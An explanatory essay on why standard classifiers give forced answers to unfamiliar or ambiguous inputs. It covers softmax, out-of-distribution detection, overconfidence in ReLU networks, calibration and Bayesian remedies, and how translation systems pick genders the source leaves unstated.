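# Forced prediction under uncertainty: when classifiers should abstain or flag an input instead of guessing

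## Why a standard classifier always gives an answer

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one category from a list its designers fix before training. A standard classifier returns a category for every input, even if the input fits none of the categories or doesn't contain enough information to choose between them. This behaviour is called forced prediction. The remedies are abstention, which means declining to answer (much of the literature calls it rejection), and flagging, which means marking the input as doubtful so that a person or a fallback system can handle it.

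In *AI in Open Worlds* (2024), Thomas Dietterich describes an insect classifier that he and his colleagues built to check the health of freshwater streams. Field workers net the insects, a laboratory photographs them, and the software sorts the photographs by genus and species. The tally indicates which pollutants have been in the water. For training, entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 taxa (named groups, such as species or genera). The classifier reached about 90% accuracy.

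Streams contain far more than the classifier's 54 taxa. The United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect and the world has about 76,000, and a field sample may also contain leaves and trash. The classifier gives each of these one of its 54 names. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018), which Dietterich co-wrote, explains that the software therefore counts unlisted species as listed ones, leading scientists who rely on the counts to draw false conclusions about the stream.

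In 2011 Dietterich roughly estimated that a suspicion score for detecting insects from novel classes had an equal error rate of 20%. This means that, at the alarm threshold where the two error rates are equal, the score misses about one in five unlisted insects and falsely flags about one in five listed ones. Dietterich concluded that the classifier was not usable until somebody dealt with the novel classes. He and his co-authors call this the open category problem, also known as the open set problem.

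### From a photograph to a label

The trouble starts in the arithmetic of the output. A neural network first turns the photograph into a long list of numbers, its features, which respond to patterns such as an edge or a patch of texture. Write them as z₁, z₂ and so on. For each label k the network holds a set of weights, and it multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the products:

ℓₖ = Σⱼ wⱼₖ zⱼ

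The sum ℓₖ is the label's logit, a raw score that can take any value, positive or negative. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σₘ exp(ℓₘ), where m runs over all the labels

Finally the program picks the label with the largest probability. That largest probability is the model's confidence.

Suppose a model covers three species, A, B and C, and someone gives it a photograph of a leaf. The leaf's veins resemble the wing pattern of species A, and the logits are 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each by the total gives about 94%, 5% and 2% (the extra point comes from rounding). The model reports species A with 94% confidence.

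This output cannot express "none of these". Softmax yields three positive numbers that sum to one, so the three species share all of the probability whatever the photograph shows. Low scores for all three species don't change this, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting ten from every logit, for example, gives −6, −9 and −10 but leaves the percentages the same. Even the least certain output, a third for each species, means that the photograph shows one of the three and that all are equally likely. The 94% is best read as "if this is a photograph of A, B or C, then it is probably A", although the condition is missing when only the number appears on a screen.

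Training doesn't correct this limitation of the output. The usual objective is to minimize cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for each training example, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. With the probabilities above, the loss is 0.07 for a photograph that shows species A and 3.07 for one that shows species B. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. Every training example has one of the three labels, so the average never includes a leaf, and a model that gives 94% to species A on a leaf has no higher training loss as a result.

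Dietterich notes that a network trained only on labelled examples of known classes learns features sufficient to separate those classes from one another. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a model that distinguishes cars from trucks. Training doesn't reward the model for learning features that separate dogs from trucks, and if a dog happens to share a feature that marks trucks, the model may label it a truck with high confidence.

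The AI safety essay *Open-Category Classification* describes a two-class classifier geometrically, as a boundary that divides the space of possible inputs in two. The boundary may separate the training examples nearly perfectly, but the two regions are far too large because every possible image falls in one of them, including images that resemble nothing in the training set. The classifier can still be confident about those images.

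The obvious fix, an extra "other" label, is hard to train because it would need examples of leaves, trash, selfies and more than a thousand American insects, as well as things nobody has thought of. In *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, an interview with Kumar (2016), Dietterich pointed out that nobody can collect labelled examples of everything outside the known classes; if we could, we would simply train the classifier on them.

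### Two ways for an input to be unfamiliar

The training distribution is the source of the training examples, formally a joint probability P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y. An input from this source is in-distribution (ID), and one from a different source is out-of-distribution (OOD). Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) observe in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that most machine learning makes a closed-world assumption, which is that all future inputs will be ID. For the insect identifier, a new photograph of one of the 54 taxa from the same laboratory set-up is ID, while a photograph of a leaf is OOD.

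Two kinds of distribution shift matter here. Under semantic shift, inputs belong to classes the model was not trained on, such as an unlisted stonefly or an airplane shown to a cat-dog classifier. Under covariate shift, inputs look different or use different wording, but their correct labels are still in the known set, as with a listed stonefly in poor field lighting or a cartoon of a cat. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes. A driving system may encounter a bicycle for which it has no category, familiar categories at night, or both shifts at once if the bicycle appears at night.

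A forced answer is always wrong under semantic shift, but it can be right under covariate shift because the correct label is on the list. Engineers usually hope that the model will generalize to a covariate-shifted input such as the night-time photograph.

Researchers disagree about whether a system should reject inputs with covariate shift. Yang and colleagues report that some favor rejection because accuracy often drops sharply on such inputs, while the mainstream of the field focuses on semantic shift and leaves covariate shift to research on robustness. Yang and colleagues side with the mainstream but allow exceptions such as medical image classification, where a cautious designer may want the system to classify only images that closely match its training data. That position seems sensible, because whether a system should flag a night-time photograph depends on what the system is for.

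### Ambiguity is a different problem

Even an input from the expected source can be ambiguous, meaning that it supports more than one answer and no model could determine which is right from the input alone. Ambiguity differs from an unknown class, where the right answer is missing from the list of options. It also differs from a lack of data, where the input determines an answer on the list but there were too few training examples to learn the rule.

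Researchers usually divide the uncertainty in such cases into aleatoric and epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, define aleatoric uncertainty as the part that comes from randomness and that no further information can reduce. A coin toss is the standard example. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, and more information can in principle reduce it. Their example is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure about this as about the coin toss, but can find the answer in a dictionary.

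A single probability doesn't distinguish randomness in the outcome from a lack of knowledge about it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin about which nothing is known, so that every possible bias is equally plausible. Both have a 50% chance of heads, because the second coin's possible biases average out to 50%.

Ambiguity corresponds fairly well to aleatoric uncertainty, and lack of data to epistemic uncertainty. Unknown classes don't fit either category well, though they resemble epistemic uncertainty because the system lacks knowledge that a person has. Epistemic uncertainty, as usually defined, is ignorance about which of a set of candidate rules is best, and every candidate maps inputs to the same list of labels. Even a perfect cat-dog rule would label an airplane a cat or a dog. Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that when new outcomes can appear, even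 assessing the uncertainty becomes difficult, if not impossible.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, illustrates part of the problem with a small example. Inputs come in two kinds, 0 and 1. A single hidden coin toss fixes the label of every input of kind 1, while each input of kind 0 gets its label from a fresh, independent toss. All the training data are of kind 0, and the task is to predict the label of an input of kind 1. More training examples provide no information about the hidden toss, so the uncertainty stays at one bit however large the dataset grows, but a single labelled example of kind 1 would remove it. This uncertainty is epistemic by the usual measure, even though the usual definition makes it irreducible. Young concludes that "reducible" means little unless one specifies whether the additional data would be more of the same or come from somewhere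 else.

More photographs of the same 54 taxa are, in effect, more inputs of kind 0. An unlisted species is a harder case than Young's example, where the right answer was one of the available labels. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls this extra difficulty ontological uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether the categories themselves are adequate, and adds it to the two familiar kinds of uncertainty.

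Aleatoric uncertainty is also not always fixed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes that overlap when the input contains one measurement but separate cleanly when it contains two, so "irreducible" uncertainty can vanish when the input includes more information. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, apply this point to chatbots, which can ask the user a follow-up question. The uncertainty in an unclear request could be called aleatoric, because the words so far don't settle what the user means, or epistemic, because the user's next reply might.

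Kirchhof and colleagues also show that experts disagree about simple cases. Suppose a learner has only two candidates left, and one is certain the label is 0 while the other is certain it is 1. The epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by how much the candidates disagree, but close to zero if measured by how many remain. Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. In experiments they cite by Mucsányi and co-workers, the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The terms are therefore useful for describing roughly what kind of uncertainty one means, but an estimate labeled "epistemic" is weak evidence that an input is unfamiliar.

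### A digit, an airplane and a pronoun

It is more informative to ask what would actually help in a given case.

Take a blurred handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9. If the training set contains plenty of blurred digits, this one is ID, and the best possible model gives about 50% to each reading. More training images won't improve on that. A sharper scan would. (If all the training digits were sharp, the blur is a covariate shift as well, and the input has both problems at once.)

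Given a clear, unambiguous picture of an airplane, the cat-dog classifier may return an even split or a confident "dog", depending on which of its features the airplane triggers. A sharper photograph wouldn't help, and neither would training on another million cats and dogs. Li and colleagues distinguish label uncertainty, which is doubt about which known label applies, from out-of-distribution (OOD) uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the input belongs to the training distribution at all. An even split between cat and dog measures label uncertainty, and a murky photograph of a real cat could produce the same split as the airplane.

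The Turkish sentence "O bir doktor" is the most instructive of the three cases. The pronoun "o" can mean "he", "she" or "it", so the sentence says that someone is a doctor without stating the person's gender, while the usual English wording does state it. A neural translation model typically builds its output piece by piece, with a softmax over a fixed vocabulary at each step. At the pronoun, "he" and "she" share the probability much as species A and B did. The words are common, the grammar is elementary, and the training data may hold thousands of sentences of the same pattern, so even a perfect detector of OOD inputs would not flag the sentence.

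More data of this sort would give the model a better estimate of how often translators wrote "he" in such sentences, but it would not show who this particular doctor is. An earlier sentence that names the doctor, or clarification from the user, would settle that. A guess has consequences for the people whom the translations describe. Kirchhof and colleagues argue more generally that a larger training set cannot fill the gap in an underspecified request, because the gap arises during use, when the user leaves something out.

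### What a system can do instead of guessing

An abstaining system can do more than withhold an answer, though sometimes that is enough. For example, the food classifier that Yang and colleagues imagine can reject a selfie without leaving anyone worse off.

When an input is ambiguous, a system can ask the user a question. A translation program can ask whether the doctor is a man or a woman, provided that the user knows. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that users lose interest in a system that asks too many questions. The program can also print both "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor" and let the reader pick, which doesn't require a reply. Giving several answers fails on the airplane, because the only possible answers are "cat" and "dog" and both are wrong.

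The natural response to an input from an unknown class is to pass it to a person. Liu and colleagues describe an insect identifier that raises an alarm for, say, 95% of specimens outside its known classes and sends every alarm to a scientist. False alarms should be kept low because the scientist's time is limited. Where no person can step in quickly enough, the system needs a safe default. Dietterich suggested to Kumar that a self-driving car could slow down and pull over when it detects something unfamiliar, but added that braking hard is a bad idea if the unfamiliar thing is snow covering an icy road. Abstaining has its own drawbacks, and whether it is better than guessing depends on how they compare with the harm of a wrong answer.

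Ambiguity and unfamiliarity call for different responses, so it makes sense to test for them separately. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a system from Mukhoti and co-workers that does this. It first checks whether the input lies too far from the training data, then measures how evenly the softmax output spreads probability across the classes, and either check alone can stop the prediction. The airplane should fail the distance check if the features separate it from cats and dogs. "O bir doktor" should pass the distance check, but it should fail the softmax check only if the model's probabilities for "he" and "she" are close. If the training data mostly pair doctors with "he", the sentence may pass both.

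## High confidence on inputs unlike the training data

The 94% that the three-species model gave to a leaf came from comparing species A with species B and C. No step of the calculation measured how well the leaf fits species A. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, express the gap by splitting the joint probability of an input x and a label y into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) · p(x)

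Softmax estimates p(y | x), the probability of each label given the input. Its output doesn't include p(x), which describes how typical the input is of the training distribution. For example, a screwdriver shown to a classifier for cows and camels has a very low p(x), but the classifier can return any confidence for it because it estimates only p(y | x).

Classifiers often assign high confidence to inputs unlike their training data. For one common type of network, confidence provably approaches 100% as the input moves away from the training data in almost any direction.

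### How distance raises confidence

Take a classifier with two classes, A and B, and no hidden layers, so that each logit is a weighted sum of the input's own values. The gap between the logits is then also a weighted sum:

g(x) = ℓ_A − ℓ_B = (w_A − w_B) · x

With two classes, softmax depends only on this gap, and simplifies to

p_A = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(x)))

Multiplying every value in the input by α makes the gap α times as large. If the gap is 1 at the original point, the confidence there is 73%. Scaling the input by 5 raises it to 99.3%, and by 10 to 99.995%.

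Once training has fixed the weights, the formula doesn't use the training examples. If they all had gaps between −2 and 2, none would get more than 88% confidence, but an input with a gap of 10, far outside that range, would get 99.995%.

Confidence depends on an input's distance from the decision boundary, where the gap between logits is zero. Moving the input parallel to the boundary, however far, doesn't change the confidence. Most models also add a constant to each logit, but this makes little difference when α is large, because the constant stays fixed while the rest of the gap grows with α.

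### The theorem for ReLU networks

Many deep networks are made of linear pieces. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network computes a single linear formula plus constants. The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own formula.

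*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) extends the two-class result. For almost any input x, multiplying x by a large enough factor α raises the network's confidence in some class to any target below 100%, such as 99.9%. Confidence tends to 100% as α grows without limit.

The theorem covers networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with ReLU or leaky ReLU units (which shrink negative numbers instead of removing them) and max or average pooling. It also requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region's formula. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak because they can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output is constant. "Almost any" excludes only inputs for which two classes tie exactly for the fastest-growing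 logit, and these inputs have zero volume.

The proof follows a ray from the origin through x. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Once the ray leaves a region it can't come back, because the stretch in between would then have belonged to the region too. The number of regions is finite, so the ray eventually runs out of new ones and stays in a single region forever. There, the logit of class k is

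ℓₖ(αx) = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ and aₖ no longer change. The class with the largest vₖ · x pulls steadily ahead of every other class, and its probability goes to 100% just as it did in the linear case.

Hein and colleagues also analyse radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of terms that shrink as the input gets farther from each training example. Far from all the examples, every logit approaches zero, so the probabilities approach an even split. Whether a classifier is highly confident far from its training data therefore depends on its architecture.

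The theorem explains less about real images than the paper's title suggests. Pixel values have fixed limits, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so an image can't move arbitrarily far along a ray. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images. A photograph of an airplane has the same pixel range as a photograph of a cat, so the theorem doesn't explain why a cat-dog classifier might confidently call the airplane a dog. A better explanation is that the airplane photograph shares features with photographs of dogs.

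To test what happens near the limits of the permitted pixel values, the researchers scaled up images of random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers from street photographs (SVHN). Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images. When the researchers projected the values back into the permitted range, each of the four networks tested still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the results. The projected images no longer lie on the ray, so this finding comes from experiments on four networks and doesn't follow from the theorem.

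The theorem as stated doesn't cover transformers, the design behind most current language models, because their attention and normalization steps aren't piecewise linear. Transformers may be overconfident too, but experiments would have to establish that.

### Fooling images and plain noise

Well before the theorem, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) found meaningless images that neural networks classified with high confidence, as they reported in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They mainly tested AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Their evolutionary algorithm made random changes to images and, for each class, kept the image that had received the highest confidence so far.

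The results depended on how the algorithm built the images. When it changed pixels independently, the images looked like television static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the classes was only 21.59%, although images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. A second version generated each image from a formula that turned pixel positions into colours, which favours symmetry and repetition. The median confidence for these images was 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for natural photographs. A smaller network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, was easier to fool. Within 50 generations, every run produced unrecognizable images that the network classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

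Many of the patterned images contained parts of the object they were labeled as. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" combined orange with the blue of water. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the evolutionary algorithm only had to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, not a whole object. Removing some of the repeated elements often lowered the confidence slightly, which fits this explanation.

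Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding a "fooling images" class and retraining. On ImageNet, the median confidence of newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. On MNIST, the method failed even after 15 rounds, and new images still reached 99.99% confidence. They suspect that the patterned images are easier to distinguish from photographs than from digits. An extra class can evidently help against one recognizable kind of unfamiliar input.

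Searching for bad inputs can show that they exist, but not how often a system will meet them. Unoptimized noise is a fairer test in this respect. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random Gaussian noise to a digit classifier and found a mean confidence of 91%. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the mean was 77%. They attribute this high confidence partly to the exponential function in softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability.

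Meaningful inputs produced high values too. The digit classifier averaged 92% on letters in printed typefaces. A program that labels parts of speech, trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, averaged 93% on weblogs and 81% on tweets. (The weblogs are a mild case, since they resemble newspaper text and the correct labels are mostly still on the list.)

The 91% figure doesn't hold for every digit classifier and every kind of noise. Hein and colleagues used a different network and smoother noise, and their standard digit classifier's average confidence was only 46%. When they searched near each noise image for the variant that produced the highest confidence, the average rose to 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that confidence tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, so it can still help rank inputs by how likely they are to be unfamiliar, even when the percentage is misleading.

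These networks are small and old by current standards, and their percentages aren't estimates for today's image or vision-language models. But *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) still lists overconfidence on OOD data among the obstacles to using deep learning where safety matters. That is a reason to measure a current model on the unfamiliar inputs it is likely to receive, rather than assume a figure from 2016.

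### Why calibration doesn't solve this

A natural response is to correct the percentages. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right, so that out of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, about 80 are correct. In symbols, with Ŷ for the predicted label, Y for the true one and P̂ for the confidence:

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured miscalibration with the expected calibration error. This method groups predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. If a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 80 right, then makes another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, its expected calibration error is 5 percentage points.

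Newer networks did worse on this measure than older ones. On CIFAR-100, the small LeNet design had a calibration error of 4.85%, while a 110-layer residual network had 16.53%, mostly from overconfidence. The likely reason, according to Guo and colleagues, is that a large network can keep reducing its training loss by becoming more confident after it has learned to classify nearly all its training examples correctly.

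Their most successful correction, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a single number T before softmax. Engineers choose the T that minimizes cross-entropy loss on held-out examples. A T above 1 spreads the probabilities out. The scaling doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Temperature scaling cut the residual network's calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%.

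A temperature of 2 changes the leaf's logits from 4, 1 and 0 to 2, 0.5 and 0, which lowers the confidence in species A from 94% to 74%. The model still predicts species A, and neither percentage measures how well the leaf fits it.

Calibration is defined as an average over some distribution of inputs, and Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, validation and test data all come from the same one. Two classifiers could give the same outputs for every insect in that distribution, yet one could report 99% confidence on leaves and the other 34%. Their calibration scores on the insects would be identical, and no amount of in-distribution testing could show an engineer which classifier they had.

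The problem is worse for unknown classes, because a forced answer is always wrong. If leaves belong to none of a three-class model's classes, its accuracy on them is zero, but its softmax confidence can't fall below 33%, so no temperature could calibrate it on leaves alone. In a mixed sample, the calibration error depends on the proportion of inputs from unknown classes. Suppose a classifier has an average confidence of 90% and is right about 90% of the time on listed species. If a fifth of the specimens are unlisted but get the same confidence, its overall accuracy is about 72%, while its average confidence is still 90%.

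Calibration helps with ambiguous inputs such as the blurred digit, but Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz note that a calibrated classifier still has no way to recognize an input that belongs to none of its classes.

The ReLU theorem also applies to networks with temperature scaling. In the linear example, setting T = 2 means an input has to be twice as far out to reach the same confidence. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, tested temperature-scaled networks on noise multiplied by 2,000 and found mean confidences between 98.4% and 100%. Temperature scaling can also increase confidence on ordinary unfamiliar images. For the MNIST network, it raised mean confidence slightly on digits and from 82.3% to 87.6% on handwritten letters.

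### Training for low confidence

Another approach is to change the training. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training set and penalized high confidence on them. In a stronger version, the training procedure searches near each noise image for the variant with the highest confidence and applies the penalty to that variant. The table gives the mean confidence of their CIFAR-10 networks, which cannot fall below 10% because there are ten classes.

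| Test images | Standard training | Noise penalty | Worst-case noise penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

Confidence on house numbers fell sharply, though none appeared in training, and the error rate on CIFAR-10 did not rise. There was no improvement on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training images. This is a serious limitation because an unlisted insect photographed in the usual laboratory set-up is much closer to the CIFAR-100 case than to noise.

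These results also come without a guarantee, because the retrained models are still ReLU networks and the theorem still applies to them. On CIFAR-10, the worst-case penalty raised the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3, so the model still reached that confidence, but typically only when inputs were scaled much further.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, obtained a guarantee by bringing back the missing p(x). Their model estimates how densely familiar data lie around an input, written p(x | in), and does the same for a broad collection of other images, written p(x | out). With M classes, it then blends the network's answer with an even split:

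p(y | x) = [p(y | x, in) · p(x | in) + (λ/M) · p(x | out)] / [p(x | in) + λ · p(x | out)]

λ is the assumed ratio of unfamiliar to familiar inputs. Both densities are sums of bell-shaped curves, and the guarantee requires the curves in p(x | out) to be wider. Far from the training data, the narrower curves fall toward zero faster, so p(x | out) dominates and the predicted probability of each of the M classes approaches 1/M. For any chosen precision, the theorem gives an explicit distance beyond which the probabilities are that close to 1/M. Another result caps the confidence throughout a neighbourhood of an input, so if the cap is low, no image in that neighbourhood can receive a high-confidence prediction.

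The guarantee depends on how "far" is defined. Meinke and Hein measure distance between pixel values, adjusted for how the training images vary. A picture of an unknown object may be close to the training data by this measure, in which case the guarantee does not cover it. They also need a sample of outside images to fit the second density.

### Uncertainty about the weights

Standard training produces one set of weights, and the network's predictions ignore any uncertainty about them. A Bayesian method uses a probability distribution over weights and averages the resulting predictions. Doing this for a whole network takes a lot of computation, but Kristiadi and colleagues showed that for two classes, applying the method to the last layer is enough. They used a Laplace approximation, which requires no retraining. It places a bell curve around the trained weights and makes it wider in directions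 where changing the weights barely affects the loss.

For a last layer with average weights μ, covariance Σ (which describes the uncertainty about the weights) and features φ, the effective logit gap is approximately

z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

The numerator is the ordinary gap, and the denominator grows with the uncertainty about that gap. In the linear example, if the gap and its variance are both 1, the confidence is 70% instead of 73%. Scaling the input by 10 multiplies the gap by 10 and the variance by 100, so the confidence is 83% instead of 99.995%. Scaling the input further hardly changes the confidence, because the numerator and denominator now grow at the same rate.

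Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence far from the training data stays below a fixed bound under 100%, but that bound can be well above 50%. Engineers can lower it by assuming more uncertainty about the weights, but this also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. In their two-class digit experiment, confidence fell from 100% to 67.5% on heavily scaled noise and from 99.9% to 79.4% on ordinary digits. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, treats good calibration on in-distribution inputs and low confidence on out-of-distribution inputs as conflicting objectives, and adds a rule for abstaining where calibration is likely to be poor.

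The proof covers only two classes, and experiments with more classes gave mixed results. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method, which needs the least computation, lowered the CIFAR-10 network's confidence to 17.4% but left the MNIST network's at 99.9%. Applying the method to all the layers takes more computation and reduced the MNIST figure to 55.6%. The paper's claim that all the Bayesian methods perform well on distant noise is therefore too strong for the last-layer method.

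The follow-up paper *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) addresses the bound by adding a component equivalent to infinitely many ReLU features. This component's variance grows with the cube of the distance instead of the square, so the denominator grows faster than the gap, z shrinks towards zero, and confidence in the two-class case falls towards 50%. Predictions near the training data stay essentially unchanged.

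Many unknown classes are hard to detect because the network gives them features close to those of the training data. The last-layer formula uses only the features φ, not the image. If the car-truck network gives a dog the same features as some truck, both get the same confidence, even with a Bayesian last layer.

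## How translation systems choose a gender the source does not state

The Bayesian methods above lower a classifier's confidence on inputs far from its training data, so they would have little effect on a familiar sentence like "O bir doktor", which is Turkish for both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor".

### Where the languages differ

Turkish "o", Finnish "hän", Hungarian "ő" and Persian "u" can each refer to a man or a woman, while English usually requires "he" or "she". Translation out of English can require a choice between gendered nouns. "Doctor" covers both sexes, but Spanish has "doctor" and "doctora", and German has "Arzt" and "Ärztin". Adjectives and verbs can require a choice too. *A taxonomy of bias-causing ambiguities in machine translation* (Měchura, 2022) gives the example "I am happy", which in French is "je suis heureux" if the speaker is a man and "je suis heureuse"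 if the speaker is a woman.

Some of these ambiguities disappear once the system reads the rest of the text. The pronoun in "She is a doctor" shows that the German word should be "Ärztin", but nothing in "I am a doctor" indicates the speaker's gender. A system that picks a form anyway makes what Měchura calls an unjustified assumption, and it is biased if its assumptions favour one reading over the other. A system that chose either form with equal probability would therefore make unjustified assumptions without being biased. The definition also covers choices unrelated to gender, such as whether "you" means one person or several, or whether to translate "river" into French as "fleuve" (a river that reaches the sea) or "rivière" (one that joins another river).

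One sentence about a mechanic shows both situations:

- The mechanic called to inform someone that he had completed the repair.
- The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair.
- The mechanic called to inform someone that they had completed the repair.

A Spanish translator should write "el mecánico" for the first sentence and "la mecánica" for the second. The third supports either. A sentence like the third is called a gender-neutral source because it doesn't state a person's gender but must be translated into a language whose usual wording does.

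Such sentences are common. Saunders and Olsen (2023), in *Gender, names and other mysteries*, searched two large collections of translated text, one of film subtitles and one of European Parliament debates. They looked for English sentences that contain a person's name but no "he" or "she", and whose translation has a gendered word near the name. "Taylor is an engineer" is an example, because they don't regard a name as a reliable sign of gender. In the English–French subtitles, 22.5% of all lines matched. Many matches were accidental, and a hand check of 100 lines found that the gendered word plausibly described the named person in 29% of them. That leaves about 6.5% of the collection, or roughly 250,000 lines. The same calculation gives between 1% and 6% for the other collections and languages. These figures exclude sentences without names, such as "I am a doctor".

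An OOD detector would not flag sentences this common, but Měchura points out that these ambiguities occur regularly and in predictable patterns, such as "I am a" followed by a profession. A program could therefore look for the patterns directly.

### The arithmetic of the forced choice

Suppose 70% of the doctors in the training data are men, and a system has learned this frequency exactly. For "O bir doktor" it gives "he" a probability of 70% and "she" 30%. Translation systems usually look for the most probable wording, so this one writes "he" every time, even though 30% of the doctors in its training data are women.

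The alternatives make more mistakes. If the system writes "he" with probability q, whatever the doctor's real gender, its expected error rate is

0.3q + 0.7(1 − q) = 0.7 − 0.4q

which is lowest when q = 1. The table applies three rules to 1,000 doctors, of whom 700 are men.

| Rule | Errors on women | Errors on men | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "he" | 300 of 300 | 0 of 700 | 30% |
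| "He" 70% of the time | 210 of 300 | 210 of 700 | 42% |
| Coin toss | 150 of 300 | 350 of 700 | 50% |

When most of the people referred to are men, always writing "he" gives the fewest errors, but all of them fall on women. The low error count is a real argument for guessing the majority gender, and a designer who objects to the result has to say which of the argument's premises is wrong.

The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If calling a woman "he" is more than 7/3 times as harmful as calling a man "she", the best guess becomes "she", and all the errors fall on men. Weighting the errors differently can change the best guess, but neither guess is fair to both groups.

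The calculation also counts each error as a separate event. Whether errors are independent doesn't change their expected number, but it may change how much harm they do. If a document mentions one doctor fifty times, a single wrong assumption can produce fifty wrong pronouns. And a reader of the 1,000 translations would never encounter a female doctor, which is arguably worse than 300 scattered mistakes.

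English often allows a neutral wording, contrary to a third premise, that "he" and "she" are the only options. Using a neutral wording is better than guessing if it is less than 30% as bad as using a wrong pronoun.

Finally, the 70% figure describes a collection of text. The share of men among living doctors may be different, and the share at the clinic where someone wrote the sentence may differ even more. If 60% of the doctors there are women, always writing "he" is wrong 60% of the time. Someone who had to guess a stranger's gender with no other information would still do best to use whatever frequency seems most relevant. So the argument holds for a system that has to guess, if both errors are equally bad and the frequencies fit the case, but it gives no reason to make the system guess.

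### The early audits

Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, put 1,019 occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics into simple sentences in 12 languages and used Google Translate to translate them into English. The Turkish sentences, for example, were "o bir" followed by the occupation. Across all languages, 58.9% of the translations had a male pronoun, 11.8% a female one and 15.9% a neutral one. The researchers could not extract a pronoun from the rest. For Turkish, 62.8% were male and 2.7% female. The gap was smaller for Finnish and Hungarian, at about 57% male and 34% female.

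Prates and colleagues held that a translation tool may reflect inequality in society but should not exaggerate it. The system in the 70/30 example fails this test even though its probabilities are accurate, because it turns 70% into 100%. An excess of "he" in the output is therefore not enough to show that a system's probabilities are skewed, since always choosing the likelier word could produce the entire excess.

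The health care results are harder to explain as guesses based on employment figures. Women held 75% of US healthcare practitioner and technical jobs, so a system guessing from those figures would mostly write "she". Google Translate produced "he" in 51.7% of cases and "she" in 22.7%. The share of women varies between occupations in this category, and US employment may not reflect what the training texts contained, but the result suggests a preference for "he" beyond what a majority guess would produce. All these translations date from April 2018, and changes to Google Translate may make them impossible to reproduce, according to the paper.

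*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, a test set that researchers still use. It contains 3,888 English sentences such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", where "her" shows that the doctor is a woman. A program matches "the doctor" to its translation and checks the gender of the translated noun. Human judges agreed with the program's results 87% of the time on average.

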